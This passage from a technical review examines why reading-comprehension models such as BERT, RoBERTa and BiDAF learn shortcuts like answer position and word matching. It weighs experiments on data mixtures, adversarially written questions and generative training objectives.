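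These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how more exceptions, more data or better pretraining could each produce the same change in behaviour. Gardner and colleagues showed that collecting more data in the same way leaves its bias unchanged. But on Marty and colleagues' account, a larger dataset with the same bias can still move a network beyond the shortcut, because the shortcut's mistakes add up as the dataset grows.

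Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits whose colour served as a shortcut. They report that as the training set grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. They have not tested it on reading. The theory also implies that too much data can do harm, because a network may eventually move from the intended solution to complicated cues that hold only in the training data.

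Ease also has a less settled definition than frequency. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines a feature's predictivity as the share of examples in which it matches the label, which is simple to count. For ease, it lists several competing measures from earlier work, including the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and how well a simple classifier can read the feature from an untrained network.

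### Which shortcut wins when all of them work

None of this work used reading comprehension. Shinoda and colleagues applied the idea to that task, using BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with two extractive datasets (SQuAD and Natural Questions) and two multiple-choice ones (RACE and ReClor). They trained the models only on questions that every shortcut they were studying could answer. The Scholastic question would qualify if September 1876 were the only date in the passage and appeared in its first sentence, and if that sentence also shared the longest run of words with the question. Because every shortcut worked on every training question, a preference for one over another couldn't come from frequency. They then tested the models on questions that only one shortcut could answer.

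In the extractive datasets, both models scored higher throughout training on questions that only the answer-position shortcut could answer than on those that only word matching or only type matching could answer. Scores on the position questions rose steeply within the first few hundred training steps, which fits the finding by Lai and colleagues that models learn shortcuts early.

The models had also learned something from the other two shortcuts, because they did better on questions that word matching or type matching could answer than on questions that none of the three could. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the models learned a mixture. That makes sense, since position and word matching only identify a sentence, and a model needs another cue to pick out the answer within it. If a passage has one date in its first sentence and another in its third, type matching alone can't choose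 between them, but a model that looks for a date in the first sentence can. The test is therefore better at showing which cue leads a model to a sentence than at showing the whole shortcut it uses.

In the multiple-choice datasets, the two shortcuts were lexical overlap and a single word associated with correct options ("and" in RACE, "a" in ReClor). Models relied more on lexical overlap early in training, but more on the single word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that attention may let a transformer recognise overlap from the start, whereas it takes hundreds of steps to learn that one word predicts the answer in a particular dataset.

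RoBERTa did better than BERT on the extractive questions that none of the three shortcuts could answer, so it had learned something beyond the shortcuts even though all three worked throughout its training data. The two models have the same architecture, and Shinoda and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' initial weights. Training data in which every shortcut works therefore doesn't completely determine what a model learns, as was also the case with Lovering and colleagues' grammatical rules.

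The experiment shows which shortcut is easiest to learn when all are equally reliable, but in real datasets some are more reliable than others. Only 32% of SQuAD's training answers are in the first sentence, whereas Sugawara and colleagues found 76% of SQuAD answers in the sentence most similar to the question. Training on ordinary SQuAD questions therefore rewards word matching much more often than choosing the first sentence, even if position is easier to learn.

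### Description lengths and loss landscapes

To put numbers on these preferences, Shinoda and colleagues computed description lengths for sets of questions that only one shortcut could answer. The sets for each dataset were the same size, and the figures are averages over five runs, in kbits:

| Dataset and number of questions | Shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (1,400) | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
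| | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions (4,000) | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE (3,000) | Word-label correlation | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor (300) | Word-label correlation | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The totals grow with the number of questions, so only figures from the same dataset are comparable. On Natural Questions, BERT needed about half as many bits when the answer-position shortcut worked as when either of the other two did. On RACE, guessing would take 2 bits for each of 3,000 questions, or 6 kbits. The word-label correlation reduced that by more than 90%, and lexical overlap by only about 30%. On ReClor, where guessing takes 0.6 kbits, lexical overlap reduced the total very little, perhaps only because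 300 questions were too few for BERT to learn from.

These results mostly agree with the models' preferences, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD. It needed fewer bits for word matching (3.73) than for answer position (4.22), but still did better on the questions where only the position shortcut worked. The difference in bits is nearly four times its standard error over the five runs, so it probably isn't chance. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learns word matching better than BERT does. That could explain the low figure for word matching, but not why RoBERTa did better with position.

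Lexical overlap in RACE is another awkward case because it is evidently easy to learn by one measure and hard by another. It leads early in training, but its description took eight times as many bits as that of the word-label correlation. This may be surprising, since *What they do when in doubt* (2020) notes that with small blocks, description length also reflects how quickly a learner finds a pattern. However, the early lead is measured in training steps on a fixed set of questions, while description length depends on how many questions a model needs.

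The sets also contain different questions, so some of the difference in bits may come from the questions rather than the shortcuts. Description length comes from training the same models on the same datasets as the preference test, so a short description is closer to a second measurement of ease of learning than to an explanation of it.

RoBERTa needed fewer bits than BERT in all ten rows of the table, so it learned every shortcut more easily, yet it was also better at questions that the shortcuts couldn't answer. Ease of learning a shortcut therefore doesn't determine how much a model relies on it. One possible explanation, based on Lovering and colleagues' ratio, is that better pretraining also made the intended solution easier to learn, perhaps by more than it did the shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues didn't measure the description length of the intended solution, which would be difficult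 because it requires questions that can be answered only by reading.

To investigate why models prefer some shortcuts, Shinoda and colleagues trained a model for each shortcut on questions that only that shortcut could answer. They then changed the model's weights by varying amounts in two random directions, computed the loss at each point on questions that all the shortcuts could answer, and plotted the results as a surface with the trained model at the centre. The preferred shortcuts tended to lie in deeper and flatter valleys, where the loss was lower and stayed about the same over a wider area. Gradient descent may find a wide valley more easily.

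This evidence is qualitative. Shinoda and colleagues compared the surfaces by eye, and they describe the match with the order of preference as rough. Each picture shows two of the hundred million or so directions in which BERT's weights can change, and other directions might look different. They also did not change the flatness of a valley to see whether the preference changed with it. Their claim that the landscape explains the preference is therefore stronger than the pictures can support.

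### How many exceptions it takes

Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of anti-shortcut questions in the training set from 0 to 100%, for one shortcut at a time. They trained BERT-base on a fixed total of 5,000 SQuAD questions or 4,000 RACE questions and looked for the mixture at which the model scored equally well on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions.

With no anti-shortcut questions in training, the model's scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions were far apart for every shortcut. The scores met when anti-shortcut questions made up 70% of the training data for answer position, 80% for the word-label correlation and 90% for lexical overlap. Beyond those points, scores on the shortcut questions fell. For word matching and type matching, the model did better on the shortcut questions at almost every mixture. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that closing the gap takes a smaller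 share of anti-shortcut questions when a shortcut is more learnable. For less learnable shortcuts, they conclude that changing the mixture isn't enough and the training method may have to change too.

The evidence for that pattern is thin, since the scores met for only three shortcuts, which came from two datasets. The percentages mean different things for different shortcuts. With four answer options, a rule unrelated to the answer is right a quarter of the time, so a neutral training set for lexical overlap contains about 75% anti-shortcut questions. At 90%, the option with the most overlap is right less often than chance, and a model trained on that set learns to avoid it. SQuAD passages average about five sentences, so a neutral training set for answer position contains about 80% anti-shortcut questions. Scores for position met at 70%, when the first sentence still contained the answer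 more often than chance. That is close to the 68% in SQuAD's full training set, which suggests that ordinary SQuAD training would produce little position bias.

Equal scores are also a doubtful test of whether a model has stopped using a shortcut. Questions on which type matching fails contain a rival answer and are harder for any reader, so a model can score lower on them even without using the shortcut. Questions on which word matching fails are probably harder too, because they are more likely to involve a paraphrase. The position of the answer has a less obvious effect on difficulty. So the remaining gaps for word and type matching don't establish that BERT was still using those shortcuts, or that better data couldn't have stopped it.

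### Do easier shortcuts need more exceptions or fewer?

Shinoda and colleagues find that more learnable shortcuts need a smaller share of anti-shortcut questions in the training set. This seems to contradict the work they build on, by Lovering and colleagues, which they summarise as showing that more extractable shortcuts need a larger share. Somebody building a training set would concentrate anti-shortcut questions on the less learnable shortcuts under the first finding, but on the more extractable ones under the second.

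The summary is fair for the models that Shinoda and colleagues used, although Lovering and colleagues' main result concerns the ratio between the description lengths of the cue and the intended feature. Lovering and colleagues also correlate the cue's description length alone with the number of exceptions needed. The correlation was −0.63 for BERT and −0.69 for RoBERTa, so easier cues tended to need more exceptions. For GPT-2 and T5 it was weak and not statistically significant.

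The two groups define "enough exceptions" differently. Lovering and colleagues count the exceptions a model needs to reach nearly perfect performance, an F-score above 0.99. Shinoda and colleagues look for equal scores on the two kinds of question, whether those scores are high or low. Suppose a model scores 60 on both kinds of question for one shortcut, and for another it scores 97 on the shortcut questions and 93 on the rest. Only the first result meets the equal-scores criterion, even though it includes far more errors. Two shortcuts can therefore rank in opposite orders under the two criteria, and both findings can be true.

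But that only shows the findings are compatible, and other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Lovering and colleagues tested no more than 50% exceptions, while Shinoda and colleagues' scores became equal only at 70% or more. The grammatical rules are simple enough for a model to apply almost perfectly, but BERT can't answer SQuAD questions that well after training on 5,000 of them. And if anti-shortcut questions are harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, models may never score equally on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions for word and type matching, however easy those shortcuts are to learn.

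A different analysis of Shinoda and colleagues' experiment could settle much of this. For each shortcut, one could train a model only on anti-shortcut questions and measure its score on such questions, then find the smallest share of them in the training data that brings another model close to that score. If the position shortcut needed the largest share, the two studies would agree. Until somebody does this, low error is a better guide than equal scores for building training sets, because two equal scores can both be low.

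## What happens when only the training data is changed

To test whether biased data causes shortcut learning, researchers have to change only the training questions, then check whether the model reads better. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of anti-shortcut questions, but the questions they swapped differed in other ways besides the shortcut. Lai and colleagues built their pairs of questions to avoid this problem, so their experiment is a more direct test.

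### Training on pairs of questions

Lai and colleagues built both of their datasets from SQuAD. For the type-matching dataset, they took questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation. They kept a question only if no more than a quarter of its content words (words other than common ones like "the") still occurred in the answer sentence, so that word matching would fail. To make the easier version of each question, they removed the sentences with rival answers. This gave them 6,306 pairs for training and 766 for testing.

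For the word-matching dataset, the researchers started with questions that shared at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence, and reworded that sentence instead of the question. The easier version contains both the original sentence and the reworded one. They also shuffled the sentences in every passage, because two adjacent sentences with the same answer could have become a new cue. The dataset has 7,562 training pairs and 952 test pairs.

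The researchers trained BiDAF and BERT-base on each dataset with the share of easier questions set at ten levels from 0 to 90%. To change the share, they swapped each question only for the easier or harder question it was paired with. They repeated every run five times.

BiDAF scored an F1 of 69 on the harder type-matching test questions after training only on harder questions, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were easier. Its scores on the easier test questions changed much less. BERT did better overall, but its scores on the harder questions also dropped as the share of easier training questions rose. Both models followed the same pattern on the word-matching dataset. On the question about Luther's graduation, BiDAF connected "graduate" with "received his master's degree" when it had trained only on harder questions. Once more than 70% of the training questions were easy, it looked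 only for a date. That share is not unusual. Sugawara and colleagues counted about 84% of SQuAD's questions as easy in 2018.

Even after training only on harder questions, both models did much better on the easier type-matching questions. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among the names or dates of the right type, which succeeds more often when the passage contains fewer of them.

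They therefore built a variant that leaves the sentences with rival answers out of both versions. In the easier version, they replaced each name with another of the same type, so Beyoncé might become Bella. In the harder version, the replacement could be a person, a time or a place, so the answer to a "who" question might be America. Models trained only on harder questions scored about equally on both versions, and the gap between the two scores widened as the share of easier questions in training rose.

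This variant is better evidence than the original dataset that the training mixture causes the gap, because the two versions no longer differ in the number of sentences or rival answers. But the text is unnatural. A reader who knows English would also hesitate to answer a "who" question with "America", so the harder version penalises ordinary knowledge of question words as well as the shortcut.

### What the models learned first

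Lai and colleagues also tested whether the shortcuts are easier to learn than paraphrase. They trained BERT separately on the easier and harder versions in 1,000 question pairs and measured its F1 on those same training questions. On the type-matching dataset, BERT reached an F1 of 90 after 250 training steps (about 1.5 passes over the data) with the easier versions and after 350 steps (about 2.1 passes) with the harder ones.

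They then tested how large a network each version requires. Pretraining several sizes of BERT would have cost too much, so they blocked some of the 768 hidden units, the numbers that its last layer passes to the output layer. After 400 training steps, BERT could reach an F1 of 91 on the easier questions with 96 units, but needed 384 on the harder ones. One question asks for the Portuguese name of the Brazilian president's home. With only 48 units, BERT correctly answered Palácio da Alvorada when the passage mentioned no other place of the right kind. When the passage also mentioned the Monumental Axis, BERT chose that instead unless it could use all 768 units.

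Blocking units leaves the layers underneath at full size, so it shows how many features the output layer needs to pick out the answer after a fixed amount of training, rather than how a smaller BERT would perform. The comparison of training steps is also hard to interpret, because the easier versions would probably help any learner, whether or not it used a shortcut. In the word-matching dataset, for instance, the easier versions contain the correct answer twice. The variant with replaced names avoids part of this problem, but Lai and colleagues don't report these two measurements for it.

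Their third measurement tracked models' scores during training on mixed data. In every case, scores on the easier questions rose quickly in the first few passes while scores on the harder ones rose more slowly, so the gap between them grew. After that, the results depended on the mixture. With 90% easier type-matching questions, BiDAF soon scored about 85 on the easier test questions and stayed there, while its scores on the harder ones hardly changed over the next 800 steps. With 10% easier questions, the gap peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24 as the score on harder questions passed 60. That narrowing is small, and much of the remaining gap may come from the guessing that the variant was designed to prevent.

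These results support the data explanation, but they also suggest that the way models are built and trained plays a part. The easier versions contain the paraphrase too, so a network that recognised paraphrases could answer nearly every question in any of the mixtures, while the shortcut reliably works only on the easier ones. If training simply produced the rule with the fewest errors, the models would learn to recognise paraphrases even when only 10% of the questions required it. Something else must lead them to the shortcut, and the order in which they improved suggests that they learned it sooner.

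Lai and colleagues attribute this to gradient-based optimisers, which they think fit the data in the easiest way available. Once the shortcut answers most of the questions, the rest have too little effect on training to make the model learn anything more sophisticated. This is essentially the loss-saturation argument. But they trained every model with a version of the same optimiser, Adam, and did not vary the loss. Their experiment therefore shows that changing the data changes what a model learns, but the optimiser's role remains a conjecture.

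### Too few hard questions or too many easy ones

BiDAF's score may have dropped from 69 to 55 because it had too few harder questions to learn from, rather than because the easier ones interfered with learning to recognise paraphrases. The type-matching training set always has 6,306 questions, so raising the share of easier ones to 90% leaves only about 630 that require recognising paraphrases. Only interference would support the claim that shortcut questions hinder a model from learning to read.

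Training BiDAF on the same 630 harder questions without any easier ones would separate the two explanations. If it still scored about 55 on the harder test questions, the scarcity of harder training questions would be enough to explain the drop. If it scored higher, say 65, the easier questions must have contributed to the drop.

Both runs would need the same number of updates. Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF for 15 passes in batches of 30, which comes to about 3,150 updates for the full set but only 315 for 630 questions. A network without pretraining might also do badly after training on so few questions because it had barely learned to mark an answer. A third run could therefore add ordinary questions that train the network to mark answers but on which the shortcut works no more often than chance.

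Lai and colleagues don't report such a control. Their variant with replaced names changes the kind of question but again keeps the total number of questions the same. The mixing experiment by Shinoda and colleagues has the same limitation.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough idea of the effect of scarcity. BiDAF's F1 was 70.1 when it was trained on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions and 54.3 when it was trained on 10,000 of them. The smaller set contained the same general kind of question, so BiDAF lost about 16 points from a nearly ninefold cut in data, without any deliberate change in the share of shortcuts. A tenfold cut in harder questions could plausibly lower the score by 14 points. The comparison isn't exact, because in the experiment by Lai and colleagues BiDAF could still learn the basics of the task from the easier questions. BERT-large, which was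 pretrained, lost only about 4 points from the same cut in SQuAD data.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Another way to change the data is to ask people for questions that models can't answer using existing shortcuts. In adversarial data collection, a worker writes a question about a passage and marks the answer, and a trained model then tries to answer it. Bartolo and colleagues kept a question only if the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or less. They used BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD, and collected 10,000 training questions with each model.

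These questions offered fewer surface cues than SQuAD's. The longest run of words shared by the question and the passage averaged between 2.0 and 2.2 words, compared with 3.0 in SQuAD. Fewer answers were dates, names or numbers, which Bartolo and colleagues attribute to the models being good at matching answer types.

They then compared models trained on the new questions with models trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The figures are F1 scores, averaged over ten runs:

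| Model | Training questions | SQuAD test | Test against BiDAF | Test against BERT | Test against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF | Written against BiDAF | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
| BERT | Written against BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
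| RoBERTa | Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written to fool BiDAF raised BERT's and RoBERTa's scores on all three adversarial tests by between 10.5 and 21.5 points and lowered their SQuAD scores by less than 3. BiDAF gained almost nothing on the adversarial tests and lost over 30 points on SQuAD, so the effect of the new data depended on the model. BiDAF did learn from harder questions in the experiment by Lai and colleagues, but those all required one skill, whereas adversarial questions require many, including comparison and background knowledge. Ten thousand adversarial questions may be too few for a network without pretraining.

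The adversarial tests exaggerate the improvement because they consist of questions that a model trained on SQuAD got wrong. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same SQuAD data with a different random seed, it scored 29.4 F1 on the test questions written against BERT, while the copy that workers had written them against scored 5.3. Some of the questions evidently exploited accidental weaknesses in that copy. Training on the questions written against BiDAF gave smaller gains on Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to defeat a model, from 68.2 to 69.8 for BERT and from 62.8 to 66.9 for RoBERTa.

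Bartolo and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to scarcity, though they designed it for another purpose. They added all of SQuAD's training questions to the 10,000 adversarial questions written against RoBERTa, which reduced the adversarial share of the training data from 100% to about 10% but left the number of adversarial questions unchanged. On the adversarial test, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 41.0 to 45.9 and BERT's from 41.2 to 47.8. Both scores should have dropped if easy questions interfered with learning from hard ones.

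A low share of hard questions is therefore not harmful in itself, at least for pretrained models that still have 10,000 of them to learn from. This favours scarcity as the explanation and roughly fits Marty and colleagues' account, in which the shortcut's mistakes add up as the dataset grows. But SQuAD's questions aren't all shortcut questions, and they also taught the models something useful about extracting answers, which could have hidden some interference. Repeating the test with the pairs Lai and colleagues built would give a clearer answer.

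### A randomised comparison

Another weakness of the comparison between SQuAD and adversarial questions is that different people wrote them at different times and under different instructions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed that difference by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions either normally or against a model. Every group received the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. All the workers received the same basic pay, and those who faced a model could double it by fooling the model with all five of their questions on a passage.

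For the BERT experiment, Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written, and the third contained ordinary questions. For each passage, all three sets had the same number of questions. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pretrained transformer, ten times on each set.

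Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's scores on the tests by Bartolo and colleagues. On the questions written to fool BiDAF, RoBERTa scored 61.9 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 55.0 after training on ordinary ones. On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, the scores were 32.2 and 23.4.

The results were mostly reversed on twelve other question-answering datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, by more than 10 points of exact match on six. RoBERTa's F1 on NewsQA was 61.9 with ordinary questions, 56.1 with the random selection of adversarial ones and 50.7 with those that had fooled BERT. One exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 46.8 with the questions that had fooled BERT and 38.9 with ordinary ones, but DROP's makers had also used a model to reject easy questions.

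Because the assignment was random, we can attribute these differences to the way the workers wrote the questions, but not necessarily to the removal of shortcuts. Workers paid to fool BERT also asked about different things. The ordinary development set contained 148 "when" questions, while the set of the same size that had fooled BERT contained 50, and the adversarial questions required arithmetic more often. Training on few "when" questions could by itself make a model do worse on another dataset that asks about dates.

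The twelve datasets are also a poor test of whether a model relies on shortcuts, because the shortcuts may work on them too. Weissenborn and colleagues' simple rule, for example, works on part of NewsQA. A model that had stopped using the rule could lose points there without being any worse at reading. It is hard to tell from total scores how much of the loss comes from giving up shortcuts, so we need tests of particular shortcuts.

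Kaushik and colleagues provide another check on interference. They added 23,100 ordinary questions from their original training data to the 11,300 that had fooled BERT, then tested the models on other questions that had fooled BERT. BERT's F1 rose from 57.0 to 61.7, while RoBERTa's and ELECTRA's changed by no more than half a point. As in the experiment with SQuAD, adding easier questions to a fixed number of hard ones did not noticeably lower scores.

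### Swapping whole datasets

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, measured reliance on particular shortcuts after changing the entire training set. They trained RoBERTa-large separately on six datasets, then divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that a given shortcut can answer and those it can't. The shortcuts included choosing an answer close to the question's words, choosing the first entity of the right type, and favouring answers of a particular length. They measured reliance on each shortcut as the relative drop in exact match from the first group to the second. For example, if a model gets 80% of the first group right and 76% of the second, the drop is 4/80, or 5%.

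| Training dataset | Average drop when the shortcut fails |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| Natural Questions | 3.22% |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
| SearchQA | 16.21% |

The last two drops are about five times the size of SQuAD's, even though the network was the same throughout. This is weaker evidence for the data explanation than it looks, because all the test questions came from SQuAD, so five of the six models were answering unfamiliar kinds of questions about unfamiliar kinds of passages. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, and SearchQA's passages are made up of text from a search engine. A model that scores low on SQuAD overall will also tend to have a larger relative drop, because a fall from 40% to 36% is twice as large in relative terms as one from 80% to 76%.

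Domain shift, the difference between the training and test material, can't be the whole explanation. NewsQA and Natural Questions also differ from SQuAD, yet models trained on them had about the same drop as the SQuAD model. Štefánik and colleagues looked for a pattern in dataset size, passage length and format, but found nothing that reliably accounted for the differences. Ruling out domain shift would require testing each model on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions from its own dataset too.

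The results also don't simply follow how common each cue is in the training data. Sugawara and colleagues (2018) found that the sentence most similar to the question contains the answer far more often in SQuAD than in TriviaQA. If models relied on word matching in proportion to how often it worked in training, the TriviaQA model should use it less. Yet its average drop is much larger than the SQuAD model's, though the average covers several shortcuts, some of which may be common in TriviaQA.

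The name AdversarialQA usually refers to the questions collected by Bartolo and colleagues, but Štefánik and colleagues cite Jia and Liang for it. Training on it produced the smallest drop of the six, but the improvement over SQuAD, 0.38 percentage points, is too small to matter. In their detailed results, Štefánik and colleagues report a different drop, 3.93%, for a RoBERTa-large model trained on SQuAD, perhaps because that average covers fewer shortcuts. Changing how they calculate the average could therefore make a larger difference than changing the training data.

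Most of that 3.93% comes from answer length, where the drop is 12.08%. The drop is 5.11% for closeness to the question's words and 1.27% or less for the other three. Exact match gives no credit for a long answer with one word missing, so longer answers may be harder for any model to get exactly right. At least part of the 12.08% drop could therefore come from the scoring rather than a learned preference for short answers.

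Štefánik and colleagues conclude that question-answering datasets share many of the same shortcuts. RoBERTa still relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts they examined when trained on AdversarialQA, and on four when trained on NewsQA. Shared biases in the datasets would explain this, but so would a preference that RoBERTa acquires in pretraining or from the usual way of training it. The experiment used one network and one training method, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

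Whatever its cause, the overlap makes testing on a new dataset less informative. When Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten models by their scores on Natural Questions, the ranking barely correlated with how little the models relied on shortcuts (a rank correlation of 0.09). The correlation was 0.70 when they ranked the models by their scores on SQuAD itself. This adds to the doubts about Awadalla and colleagues' comparison of hundreds of models, because they measured robustness by performance on other datasets.

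### Recent tests on language models

Researchers have also begun to look for effects of biased data in the further training of general-purpose language models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about what the characters in a story believe. In one dataset, Hi-ToM, a reader may have to work out where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. But a simple rule gives the right answer 95% of the time, without considering what the others think. It picks the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene.

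Zhong and colleagues trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, another dataset they had found to be full of shortcuts, and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to between 94.3 and 96.1% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to between 34.0 and 35.3% on Hi-ToM. The smaller model showed the same pattern. Results were similar whether the models were trained on correct answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own answers are correct.

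Zhong and colleagues conclude that the dataset, rather than the training method, is the root cause. Their result shows that the problem isn't specific to one of these methods. But they changed the method and kept the data the same, so a cause that the methods share, such as gradient descent, would produce the same result. In their other experiments, they used datasets in which they had found no shortcuts, and reinforcement learning with written reasoning also improved scores on unfamiliar datasets. But the datasets in which they found no shortcuts also differ from ExploreToM in subject and type of question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts.

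Hi-ToM is also an awkward choice of test because a shortcut answers nearly all its questions. A lower score there doesn't establish that a model has become worse at reasoning about beliefs, since it could instead have become worse at finding the shortcut. A better experiment would remove the shortcut questions from ExploreToM, train a second model on the same number of remaining questions, and compare both models on stories where no known shortcut works.

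Even that would cover only the shortcuts the researchers had found. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example from video question answering. The training data had already been filtered to remove questions that a model could answer without the video, but models still learned a shortcut from regularities linking the questions to their answers, whatever the amount of data or the underlying network. Min and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they repaired HotpotQA.

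## What happens when the data stays biased and the training objective is changed

The reverse experiment keeps the biased questions and changes the training objective. If standard cross-entropy on the answer causes shortcut learning, a different objective should produce a model with better reading comprehension from the same data. Some researchers have trained models to predict the question as well as the answer. Others have discouraged models from using a cue the researchers had already identified, or given less weight to training examples that seemed to teach the wrong rule.

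### Predicting the question from the answer

Ordinary extractive models learn the probability of the answer given the question, which is called discriminative training. Generative training also teaches a model the probability of the question given the answer. The model that Lewis and Fan built minimises

L = −log p(a | c) − Σₜ log p(qₜ | a, c, q₀ … qₜ₋₁)

Here c is the passage, a is the correct answer, and qₜ is the question word at position t. The first term is the answer prior, which measures how likely a span is to be an answer before the question is known. The second sums the loss for predicting each question word from the answer, the passage and the earlier question words. To answer a question, the model multiplies p(a | c) by p(q | a, c) for each of 250 likely spans and picks the span with the highest product. By Bayes' rule, that span is the most probable of the 250 given the question.

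In the question about the Bond producer who wouldn't confirm that the script had changed, a discriminative model has almost nothing left to learn once the word "producer" has made it confident that the answer is Michael G. Wilson. The generative loss also includes a term for the word "Mexican". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, the term is 6.9. If it learns to connect the word to the rumour that Wilson denied and raises the probability to 0.1, the term drops to 2.3. The loss therefore doesn't saturate, and the model can keep learning from the question after the answer has become obvious.

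However, the model can also predict "Mexican" just because the passage mentions Mexico, whichever answer it is considering. That lowers the loss but doesn't help it choose an answer, since the word is then equally probable for every candidate. Lewis and Fan acknowledge that their model can learn to predict questions well while ignoring the answer, so they added a second stage of training. It uses a discriminative loss to make the question more probable under the correct answer than under up to 100 other likely answers.

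To test the model on biased data, they made three training sets of roughly 1,000 SQuAD questions each, whose answers were numbers, dates or people. Every training passage contained only one entity of the answer's type, so type matching always worked. The test passages contained several. They compared their model with BiDAF and QANet, another discriminative network, and the scores are F1:

| Model | Numbers | Dates | People |
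|---|---|---|---|
| First entity of the right type | 35.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| BiDAF | 42.1 | 43.8 | 37.3 |
| QANet | 40.6 | 47.8 | 38.6 |
| Generative model, answer prior only | 45.5 | 43.9 | 38.8 |
| Complete generative model | 67.6 | 72.5 | 61.9 |

The two discriminative networks did little better than rules that ignore the question, while the generative model scored at least 23 points higher than either on every set. Its advantage was much smaller on Jia and Liang's adversarial questions. It scored 47.3 on the harder version of that test and 57.8 on the easier one, compared with 46.6 and 56.0 for the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, the best earlier system in the comparison. Those are gains of 0.7 and 1.8 points. Lewis and Fan report a gain of up to 2.1 points, which is the gap to QANet.

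The difference between the two tests may show what the model learned. In the biased sets, type matching fails at test time but word matching may still work, so a model could find the right date by picking the one nearest the question's words. Word matching also fails on the adversarial sentences. Generative training may therefore have replaced a model's reliance on one word of the question with a more thorough form of word matching. That would be an improvement, but not the intended solution.

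### What else was different

The two models differed in much more than their training objective. Lewis and Fan's generative model used word representations from language models that they had pretrained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of SQuAD's passages, while BiDAF had only pretrained word vectors. A version of BiDAF with similar pretrained representations and an extra attention layer would have been a fairer comparison. Its F1 on the ordinary SQuAD test was 85.8, higher than the generative model's 83.9, but the results on the biased sets don't include it.

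The networks also differed in structure. The generative model processes the passage a second time for each candidate answer, with the candidate's words marked. This is practical because generative training needs the second pass only for the correct answer. The new objective therefore made the new structure possible, which makes their effects harder to separate.

Lewis and Fan tested parts of their model separately, but nearly all of those tests used ordinary SQuAD questions. Without the generative stage, the model's F1 fell from 83.7 to 72.2, and without the discriminative stage it fell to 80.1. The first result is good evidence that the objective mattered to this network. But 72.2 is about 5 points below BiDAF's score, so the network was evidently poorly suited to discriminative training alone.

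The only partial version they report on the biased sets is the answer prior, which never sees the question. Its low scores show that the pretrained representations can't find the answers from the passage alone. But to isolate the effect of the objective, we would need to know how well the same network and representations do with discriminative training on the biased questions, which these scores don't show.

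Training set size is another problem, because generative models often need fewer examples than discriminative ones. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a generative model to write the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the label. With 500 MNLI pairs for each of the three labels, it scored 60.6%, compared with 49.8% for ESIM, a discriminative network whose only pretrained part was its word vectors. With the full training set, ESIM led by 76.7% to 67.5%. The small training sets were not made more biased than the full one, so extra bias can't explain the generative model's lead on them.

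BiDAF and QANet may therefore have done badly partly because a thousand questions were too few for them. To check this, Lewis and Fan could have trained all the models on a thousand questions whose passages contained several dates, numbers or people. If the generative model had led by 25 points on those questions too, its lead on the biased sets would be weak evidence that it relied less on shortcuts.

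Ding and colleagues also tried several losses for the discriminative stage, including one that can't saturate. Their "infinilog" loss is

−log p(correct) + log Σ p(wrong)

where each p is the probability of the second sentence given the first and one of the labels. With two labels, this is just −m, the negative of the margin. Its slope has size 1 at every margin, so the training signal never fades. Infinilog worked better overall than the ordinary log loss that Lewis and Fan had used. But so did the hinge loss, which does saturate. The improvement over log loss therefore doesn't seem to depend on keeping the training signal alive. These experiments concerned small, unbalanced or mislabelled training sets rather than particular shortcuts, so they test the saturation argument only indirectly.

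### Generative training with a matched network

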